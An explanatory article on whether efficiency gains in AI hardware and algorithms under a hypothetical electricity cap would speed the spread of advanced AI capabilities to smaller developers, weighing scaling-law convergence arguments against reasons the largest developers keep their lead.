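# Whether efficiency-led AI progress under a power cap speeds the spread of AI capabilities

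## What a power cap, an efficiency gain and proliferation are

Training and running large AI models takes a lot of electricity, so a shortage could limit how much computing AI developers can do. This limit is called a power cap, and it can come from a lack of power stations, long waits for grid connections or a law. A developer under a cap can still build better models, but it has to get more out of each chip and watt instead of adding more of them. The question is whether this kind of progress spreads advanced AI more widely and sooner than building ever larger data centres would.

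People disagree about whether efficiency gains speed the spread of AI capabilities because a gain helps every developer who obtains it. A method that lets a small company reproduce last year's best model with a tenth of the computing also lets the richest developer make something new with the computing it already has. Some expect smaller developers and freely downloadable models to catch up, while others expect the largest developers to apply the same gains to bigger budgets and stay ahead. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, conclude that efficiency does not straightforwardly erode the leaders' advantage, and that it is far from clear how competition between developers will evolve.

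### From electricity to capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that go into training a model. It is the product of four things:

training compute = power × time × operations per joule × utilisation

A watt is one joule per second, so power in watts multiplied by time in seconds gives energy in joules. Hardware energy efficiency is the number of operations the chips perform per joule. Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of any run waiting for data or for one another.

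Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts for 90 days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a facility needs about 2.5 times the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling take the rest. (The multiplier comes from a recent type of Nvidia server, and older ones will differ somewhat.) That leaves 40 megawatts for the chips. The Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule in a 16-bit number format, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). If the chips average 40% of that peak, which is an assumption, the run comes to

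40 × 10⁶ watts × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds × 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is about the size of recent training runs for the most capable language models, which Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts at around 10²⁶ operations.

A developer short of power can instead train for longer, keep its chips busier, or give the final training run a larger share of the power it has. There seems to be room for the last option, since Ostrovsky reports estimates that the final run takes less than a quarter of research compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. But the developer would then run fewer experiments, which are one source of better methods.

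Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a given capability needs, and it improves with better training methods and data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If a given capability now needs half the operations it needed in the base year, the run above counts as 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute but uses the same amount of electricity.

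*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a similar chain that starts with money. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h represents the price performance of hardware. The budget yields performance p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency. Both functions rise over time. Under a power cap, the scarce input is energy, so operations per joule replaces operations per dollar in their model.

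### Why a power cap is not a compute cap

If a regulator or grid operator capped a developer's electricity supply at its current level, the developer could still replace its old chips with more efficient ones. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, the amount of computing a fixed power supply can support doubles about every two years.

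A comparison of existing sites shows the difference. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest data centres in late November 2026, and adds a Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). IT power is the capacity that the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. Computing is measured in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI defines by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. The last column is the ratio of the two before it.

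| Data centre | IT power (MW) | Computing (thousand H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769 | 1,210 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 | 81 | 480 |

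Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing. Horinger, which runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, gets well under half as much computing per megawatt as Abilene, so the same cap would leave a developer there with far less computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the error on its IT power estimates as within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. Small differences in the last column therefore mean little, but the gap between Horinger and Abilene is larger than a factor of 1.4.

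New Carlisle also shows the effect of a new chip generation within one site. It uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips today. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) projects an extension with Trainium3 chips by March 2028 that would add 928,000 H100-equivalents on 888 megawatts, about a third more computing per megawatt than the existing buildings have. Across the industry, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing every 7 months. Those rates are equivalent to growth of 2.3 and 3.3 times a year, and their ratio of 1.4 is in line with the 40% annual gain in energy efficiency.

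New chips cost money, however. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of New Carlisle so far at $39 billion. A developer that cannot pay for replacement chips gets none of the 40%, so a power cap is close to a compute cap for that developer.

The effect of a power cap also depends heavily on what it limits. Epoch AI finds that average consumption at large AI data centres is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Under a cap on the size of a grid connection, a data centre could still use some of that spare capacity, which a cap on energy consumed would prevent. A limit at one site also doesn't limit a whole company. Frontier training could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue, more than the roughly 7 gigawatts the largest US power plant can generate, but Ostrovsky expects developers to get round this limit by linking several data centres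 with fibre-optic cable.

### Efficiency in hardware, in training and in use

"Efficiency" can mean several things, including hardware energy efficiency and algorithmic efficiency. Chips with better hardware energy efficiency need less electricity for both training and using AI models, and a developer gets them by buying newer equipment. Algorithmic efficiency comes from the training method. A developer can keep a more efficient method secret, but anyone who learns it can, at least in principle, apply it to the chips they already own. Pilz and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

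Inference is running a trained model to answer a request, and inference efficiency is how little compute or energy the model needs to produce a given output. Ostrovsky estimates that a typical chatbot response takes about 100 trillion operations, so one frontier training run takes as many operations as a trillion responses. A short exchange with a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. AI agents need substantially more because they work through longer tasks, taking in more text and doing more reasoning.

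The number of operations the world's chips can perform is a poor guide to how much of this work they can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity. The use of existing models could therefore grow rapidly even under a cap that holds back the training of new ones.

### What counts as proliferation

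Proliferation is growth in the number of actors who can train, obtain or run a model with a given capability. An actor may be able to do one of these without the others.

Training a model takes chips, electricity, data and know-how, and gains in hardware and algorithmic efficiency make it easier. Obtaining an existing model takes only its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, and requires no gain in efficiency. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and a thief could steal weights that a developer has kept private. Pilz and colleagues point out that release is irreversible, whereas a company that serves a model from its own computers can continue to moderate what customers do with it. Running a model at useful scale depends on inference efficiency as well as access to the weights. Someone with the weights and a handful of chips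 can query the model but cannot keep thousands of copies working around the clock.

Pilz and colleagues describe what efficiency gains do to the first of these abilities by means of two effects.

- The **access effect**: efficiency gains lower the compute needed for a fixed capability, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
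- The **performance effect**: efficiency gains raise what every actor, including the largest, can achieve with a fixed budget. Whoever still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could afford two hundred such training runs, or one much more ambitious one.

The dollar figures reflect cheaper chips as well as better methods. On a graph of performance against investment, a single shift of the curve produces both effects, because moving it left also moves it up. The basic model assumes that all actors get the same gains and keep their spending constant. Under these assumptions, the developer with the largest budget reaches each new capability first, and the others reach it later.

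The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, and the public frontier includes only those that developers have released. A leader is a developer at the frontier with the largest compute budget, and a follower is a developer with a smaller budget trying to match it. The lag is the time a follower or an open-weight model takes to match a capability after it first appears at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a measured score such as prediction error, from capability, which is what a model can do in the real world. Performance tends to rise smoothly while capabilities may appear abruptly, so a follower with a slightly worse score may lack a particular capability altogether.

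### Power and chips in late 2026

No power cap binds the industry as a whole at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown since then, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suggests they may reflect a lull between chip generations.

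Running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracked in late November had a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 with cooling and other overheads. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, and the largest under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

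Ostrovsky describes grid connections as a local bottleneck, which companies have avoided by generating their own power, typically from natural gas. SpaceXAI did this for Colossus 2 in Memphis by putting gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). If current trends continue, US AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of US industry in 2025. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up, because energy is cheap relative to chips and a company willing to pay for the chips will pay for the power. Chips are also a constraint, and demand for them still exceeds supply, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains.

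A binding cap is therefore hypothetical. It would require a change of policy, or a failure to build generation and grid connections as fast as in recent years. It would also sharply slow the growth of training compute for frontier language models, which has been about fivefold a year since 2020. With power frozen, better chips alone would allow growth of about 1.4-fold a year.

### Where the two views part

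Neither view needs to dispute the arithmetic above. The disagreement is over who would get the gains and how quickly.

The effect of a power cap depends largely on which developers it limits. If it stopped the largest developers from adding gigawatts while smaller ones still had room to grow, the gap in compute would narrow, but if scarce power went to the highest bidder, the gap could widen. The pace of algorithmic progress is also disputed, as is whether the gains work for small budgets. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that the gain grows with training compute, and a series of these would favour whoever has the most compute. It is also uncertain whether scarcity speeds up the search for efficiency gains. Epoch AI suggests that a compute shortage may lead companies to work more on serving models efficiently, and expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's frontier quickly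 with or without a shortage.

Other disagreements concern what happens after a leader has built a model. One is how much of followers' progress comes from copying, either by learning from published methods or through distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The answer affects whether efficiency deserves the credit for that progress. Another is how long the lag is for open-weight models, and whether it is shrinking. A third is the cost of running a downloaded model, which rises with test-time compute, the compute a model uses while working on a task, for example on longer reasoning or more attempts. A follower may have the same weights as a much richer company and still be unable to afford the amount of reasoning that makes the model so capable.

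## The case that efficiency-led progress spreads capabilities faster

The case for faster spread combines four claims. First, a power cap stops the largest developers from extending their lead by building bigger clusters, the groups of chips that work together on a training run. Second, progress then has to come from ideas, which can spread between developers, unlike clusters. Third, each useful idea lowers the cost of a given capability. Fourth, extra compute brings diminishing returns, so having a small budget puts a follower at less and less of a disadvantage.

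The first three claims imply only that existing capabilities get cheaper, and people who expect the leaders to stay ahead can accept that. Showing that followers also end up close to the frontier requires the claim about diminishing returns.

### Clusters stop growing while ideas travel

Without a cap, a leader can widen its advantage every year by spending more. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) puts the growth of investment in the largest training runs at about 3.6-fold a year. If a leader starts with 100 times a follower's budget and grows its own at that rate while the follower's stays the same, the ratio reaches nearly 1,300 after two years. A cap on the leader's electricity would keep the ratio closer to 100.

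This argument holds only if the power cap limits the leader at all its sites and doesn't limit followers more tightly. It fails if the leader can get around the cap by replacing chips faster than followers can, or by moving power from experiments to the final training run, and both are plausible.

A developer may be able to adopt a better training method just by reading about it, whereas building another gigawatt of data centre capacity costs tens of billions of dollars. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google's competitors adopted it. Methods can also leak when staff change jobs, and teams working on the same problem may find the same solution independently.

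This helps followers only if good ideas reach them before leaders have moved on to better ones, and if the ideas work on smaller clusters. Secrecy could slow the spread a lot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, accepts that a frontier company may keep its data and methods to itself, but argues that followers still converge with leaders on some measures in the long run, as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely. That could take a very long time. With the growth rates in *Meek Models*, a follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year if it gets every algorithmic gain, and only 1.4-fold if it gets none and relies on better hardware.

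### The price of entry falls

The access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe can be large. If energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, a developer could match the result of a 100-megawatt, 90-day training run five years later with about 110 kilowatts for 90 days, which many universities and medium-sized companies could supply.

The calculation assumes that algorithms will keep improving as quickly after a cap limits the experiments that leaders can run. It also leaves out the costs of data and skilled staff, which may not fall at the same rate. And the spread of an old capability matters only if it is still useful or dangerous enough five years later.

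### Why extra compute buys less and less

Gundlach and colleagues call a model trained on a small, fixed budget "meek", and ask how far it falls behind the best models over time. They measure performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. In an example from Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), a model sees "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a quarter gives 1.39, so lower is better.

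A scaling law relates loss to training compute. The paper uses this one, where C is effective compute in FLOP:

L(C) = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, called the reducible loss, so the first increase removes much more than the fifth.

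Suppose a leader has 100 times a follower's compute, and that both get the same efficiency gains. This is roughly what the argument expects under a cap. The scaling law then gives:

| Follower's compute (FLOP) | Leader's compute (FLOP) | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10²² | 2.55 | 2.12 | 0.43 |
| 10²² | 10²⁴ | 2.12 | 1.90 | 0.21 |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 1.90 | 1.80 | 0.10 |

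At a shared growth rate of 3.9-fold a year, moving down one row takes about 3.4 years. In the first row, the follower typically gives the correct token a probability of 8% and the leader 12%. In the last row, the figures are 15% and 16.5%. The follower would still need 100 times as much compute to match the leader, but its disadvantage from having less compute has shrunk by three quarters.

### Convergence without a cap

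The authors make a stronger claim than this, because they let the leader's budget keep growing. Both developers start with $1,000, which they take to buy about 10²⁰ FLOP in 2017. The meek developer spends $1,000 on every later model, while the leader's spending grows by g_i = 3.57 a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, at g_h = 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, at g_a = 2.8. After t years the difference in loss is

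ΔL = A[(g_h g_a)^t C₀]^−α − A[(g_h g_a g_i)^t C₀]^−α,

where A = 1070, α = 0.155 and C₀ is the starting compute. Both terms shrink towards zero, the leader's faster. The difference therefore rises at first and then falls. With these numbers it peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years the leader is spending over $330 million against $1,000, and the difference is down to 0.09.

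The date of the peak depends on the starting budget and the scaling law. If the meek developer has a budget of $25,000 to $50,000, which is what GPT-2 cost in 2019, the peak comes in the early to mid 2020s. An older scaling law with a smaller exponent delays it to about ten years after the start.

The paper also models a case where the leader's investment stops growing after five years, which it says energy limits could cause, and finds that this makes little difference. By the formula above, the ten-year gap would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. So if loss is the right measure, followers get close to the leader with or without a power cap, and the cap brings them only slightly closer.

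In the paper, someone who only wants to run a model does even better. Based on falling prices, the paper estimates that the size of model a user can run for a cent per million tokens grows ninefold a year. Under its scaling assumptions, a model ten times larger corresponds to 100 times the training compute. The user therefore catches up quickly and can eventually afford to run the best model, if someone makes it available.

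The paper's evidence is weaker than its theory. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best models at any price had narrowed remarkably. To compare training budgets, they had to use model size as a stand-in for compute. That gap looked constant or growing, but they call the data inconclusive.

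They conclude that limits on compute, such as US export controls on chips and rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, may delay the spread of frontier capabilities but not prevent it. Once capabilities spread, regulators would have to monitor many more systems or regulate something else, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs. Before then, there may be a "governance window" in which a few large developers are well ahead. Rules can target those developers, and trusted organisations can design safety procedures before everyone has similar models. They add that this window also lets small groups accumulate power.

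### Small differences in loss can matter a lot

The main objection is that two models with almost the same loss may differ greatly in what they can do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how this could happen in long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is then

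H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of finishing 693 steps. Its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, but it could do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

To test this, they gave open-weight models a list of words, each with a number. Every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. Each family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law. Reasoning before answering also made a big difference. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even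 four steps in one turn, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. A follower might therefore make up for a smaller model with test-time compute, if it can pay for it.

OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. But the difference between GPT-4 and the model that does original mathematics is only about 0.15.

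Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, the initial training on text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan uses.

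It is less clear how much this matters for followers. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* covers 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed loss, their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A result about convergence in loss therefore leaves out roughly half of the progress. But the developers in this sample publish their models, so the gains from later training are evidently not confined to closed labs.

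It is also unclear whether returns are diminishing as steadily as the scaling law implies. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, whereas the scaling law predicts a slowdown if effective compute grows steadily. OpenAI may have found much better methods or data, in which case convergence depends on how soon others get them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts that it is.

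### The authors' answer

Gundlach and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found that the gap in scores also grows and then closes. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the gap still closes, but later.

They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, so it rises from 6 in the first row of the table to about 25 in the last. This supports convergence, but only weakly, since 25 tokens is just a sentence or so. They concede that their result may not hold for competitive settings or for models that learn from their own synthetic data.

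In the 2026 follow-up, Fogelson and colleagues show that convergence depends on the measure. They prove that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. Without an upper limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Chess has both kinds of measure. Engines may keep getting stronger with more compute, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the extra strength makes no difference to winning against humans.

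Reliability follows a similar pattern. Under simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate is proportional to its reducible loss, and halving either takes about 90 times as much compute. In every row of the table above, the follower's reducible loss is 2.04 times the leader's, so it makes about twice as many mistakes and can complete tasks about half as long, however good both models become. This gap soon stops mattering to someone who needs a ten-step task done, but it still matters to someone who wants to hand over the longest possible project, where the leader might manage 10,000 steps and the follower 4,900.

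A power cap matters more on measures like this. If the cap holds the leader's budget at 100 times the follower's, the leader's tasks stay about twice as long as the follower's, but that gap widens if the leader's budget keeps growing faster. Diminishing returns therefore favour followers only if some level of the capability is good enough, or if something stops the leader's compute advantage from growing.

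Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangerous capabilities may have such a level, for example helping a novice through key steps of making a weapon. Others, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly it adapts to defenders, may not. Where only the best model wins, as in bidding for a contract, even a tiny lead can secure the whole reward. Convergence can also be slow where it does happen. With the follow-up's growth rates and no cap, a developer with a fixed budget follows the frontier's path at about 55% of its speed. The developer reaches the frontier's fifth-year performance in about year nine, and its lag in time keeps growing even after the gap in scores starts to close.

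## The case that the largest developers keep their lead

People who expect the leaders to stay ahead argue that when more efficient methods let a follower build last year's best model, the leader uses the same methods to build a better one, so the gap doesn't narrow. On this view, the developer with the most compute reaches each new capability first, with or without a power cap.

### Why a shared gain leaves the ranking unchanged

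The argument was originally about data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examined the intuition that methods needing less data would expose data-rich AI companies to more competition. They found it only partly correct, and introduced the access and performance effects to explain why. In their model, a system trained on d data points reaches performance f(d), which always rises with d. A more efficient method changes this to f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d, as if every developer had more data. As long as g(d) rises with d, the developer with the most data still has the best system.

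How far the gap narrows depends on the form of g. A method may act like a fixed amount of extra data, so that g(d) = d + c, as Tucker and colleagues suggest for transfer learning, where a model is trained on one dataset and then another. Or a method may make every data point more valuable, so that g(d) = a × d.

A fixed addition and a multiplier have very different effects when applied to compute instead of data. Suppose a leader has 10²⁴ FLOP and a follower has 10²². If both receive the equivalent of an extra 10²⁴ FLOP, the leader's advantage falls from 100 times to about 2 times. If a new method makes each operation worth ten old ones, the advantage stays at 100 times. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency treat it as a multiplier, which preserves the ratio. Building on someone else's published model is closer to a fixed addition, so the case for a lasting lead is weaker there.

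### Three developers and one new capability

Pilz and colleagues apply the idea to compute with an example of three kinds of actor. Large compute investors try to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as big companies that add some AI to their products, spend significant sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. A model gains "Capability X" when its performance passes a certain level, and at the start none of the three can afford to reach that level.

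Their diagrams are conceptual and have no time scale, but some invented numbers make the sequence easier to follow. Suppose the three actors have 10²⁶, 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP, and that Capability X takes 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. The table shows each actor's effective compute as efficiency improves for everyone.

| Efficiency relative to the start | Large investor | Secondary actor | Individual |
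|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| 10 | 10²⁷ (reaches X) | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 10²⁹ | 10²⁷ (reaches X) | 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 10³¹ | 10²⁹ | 10²⁷ (reaches X) |

When the individual reaches X, the large investor has 10,000 times the effective compute that X requires. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect smaller companies to specialise. Some had already done so by 2023, with models much weaker than GPT-4 overall but better at finance, coding assistance or role-play.

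The example assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone has equal access to improvements, and that nobody can use a model that someone else trained. The paper later relaxes all three assumptions. Spending was in fact rising quickly at the time. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. A power cap that froze every developer's electricity supply would bring the industry closer to the paper's simple model. It would remove one cause of the widening gap, but the large investor would still come first in every row of the table.

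### What leaders do with the compute they save

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for steam power as it became cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and use the broader term "rebound effect" when extra use offsets the savings from efficiency.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a similar effect in AI training in his early 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He calls an efficiency gain a "compute multiplier". If a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train, a multiplier of 2 cuts the cost to $5 million. But he argues that a company that had planned to spend $10 million still spends that much or more, because a better model is worth so much. He says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about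 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10, and that the savings go entirely into smarter models.

Amodei runs one of the leading companies and was arguing for export controls on its Chinese competitors, so his account isn't neutral, but the growth in training budgets is consistent with it. The rebound also isn't limited to today's leaders. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he expected several developers to make models of existing quality very cheaply, and several, probably including the Chinese company DeepSeek, to spend much more on stronger ones.

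Under a power cap, a company can't respond to an efficiency gain by using more electricity, but it can still reuse the compute it saves, so part of the rebound remains. Suppose a leader devotes a quarter of its compute to its final training run and finds a way to double its training efficiency. It can double the effective compute of that run, or do the run as planned and free an eighth of its total compute for other uses. A follower that gets the same efficiency gain has the same options on a smaller scale. The rebound then leaves the leader's relative advantage in compute unchanged, whereas without a cap it can also increase that advantage.

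The largest developers can use the compute they save for inference. In Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, Heim and Pilz write that reasoning models get predictably better with longer reasoning. As AI systems take on the work of employees, a company's compute could determine how many of these systems it can deploy and how capable each one is. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that more chips also let developers run more experiments and generate more training data.

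The largest developers may also earn more from the same improvement. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a method that increases user engagement by 5%, which is worth far more to a company with many users than to one with few. Under a power cap, the extra revenue could pay for more efficient chips.

### Improvements that followers don't get

Pilz and colleagues doubt that followers get each improvement as soon as leaders do, which the argument so far has assumed. Large developers can afford big research teams, so they often discover methods first, and they have become reluctant to publish them. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. By January 2025, according to the national security publication Lawfare, American frontier labs other than Meta had largely stopped publishing their methods.

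A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

Leading developers can keep their own methods secret while using what others publish. DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of its R1 model along with a detailed paper on its methods. Amodei expected both American and Chinese labs to apply DeepSeek's innovations to training runs costing billions of dollars, if they hadn't already found them.

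The value of secrecy depends mainly on how long it lasts. Suppose a leader has 100 times a follower's compute and algorithmic efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, as *Meek Models* assumes. If each of the leader's methods reaches the follower a year late, the leader has a constant 280-fold advantage in effective compute, almost three times its advantage in compute alone. If the follower never learns or rediscovers any of them, the advantage grows to about 17,000-fold in five years. The second case is unrealistic, because followers pick up or rediscover some methods.

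A power cap wouldn't remove this advantage, and it might make some kinds of private knowledge more valuable. Google, Amazon and Meta design their own AI chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect these companies' internal teams to get the chips earlier than outside customers and pay less for them. If electricity is scarce, a company whose own chip is more efficient can also do more computing than a competitor with the same amount of power.

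Followers may gain less than the largest developers even from methods that everyone knows, because many innovations are scale-dependent, as Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026).

A leader can also keep its best models private. Followers then can't learn from those models' answers, but the leader can still use the models for research. Pilz and colleagues suggested in a footnote that if models become good enough to improve algorithms or hardware, leaders could run more and better automated researchers and pull further ahead.

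Some evidence now supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share due to AI below half, because Anthropic would also have had a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute.

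Both explanations favour a large developer. A power cap would slow the growth of research compute, but a strong private model could keep speeding up a leading developer's work even after the developer's electricity supply stopped growing.

### When the lead shrinks

Pilz and colleagues expect followers to close the performance gap when leaders approach a ceiling. Sometimes the ceiling is technical, because a model has learned all it can about a task from its data. More often it is practical. For example, software that recognises a fixed set of voice commands doesn't become more useful by understanding rare words. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a richer developer had little left to gain. Rapidly diminishing returns would have a similar effect, a possibility that *Meek Models* develops.

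However, a model that scores near the maximum can still have room for large gains, since a slight increase in reliability lets it complete much longer tasks. Tucker and colleagues argue that a leader may therefore gain more from a small improvement near the maximum than a follower gains from a larger improvement at a lower score.

Leaders also benefit when a product becomes useful only above some performance threshold, as with self-driving cars. An efficiency gain may lift just one or two companies over the threshold, and they then have the market to themselves until further gains let others in. In a winner-take-all market, the first company may stay dominant even after it loses its technical lead. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it harder for customers to switch.

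A new kind of training can also narrow the gap for a while. When developers began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, they all spent little on it, and Amodei wrote that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. So several companies could make good reasoning models at about the same time. He expected this period to end quickly as spending on this stage rose to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Under a power cap, the leaders would have less room to scale up a new method this way, unless they took compute from something else.

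### How long a lead lasts and when it matters

The argument gives good reasons to expect some developer to stay ahead, but it doesn't establish how long that lead would be. Each row of the table could take a month or a decade. If the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls 2.8-fold a year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs about four and a half years to reproduce the leader's current model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, the same follower would need only 13 to 20 months. Both results are consistent with Pilz and colleagues' argument.

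How closely the lead follows the size of training runs is also uncertain. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the efficiency assumed earlier for H100 chips, a 100-megawatt site could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two months. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that developers well behind the frontier may already have, or soon have, enough compute to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's figure is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

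If many developers could afford runs of this size, the leaders' advantage must come largely from better methods, data and research. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research. A lead based largely on methods, data and research is less vulnerable to a cap on the final training run but more vulnerable to leaks, since a follower that obtained the methods might already have the chips to use them.

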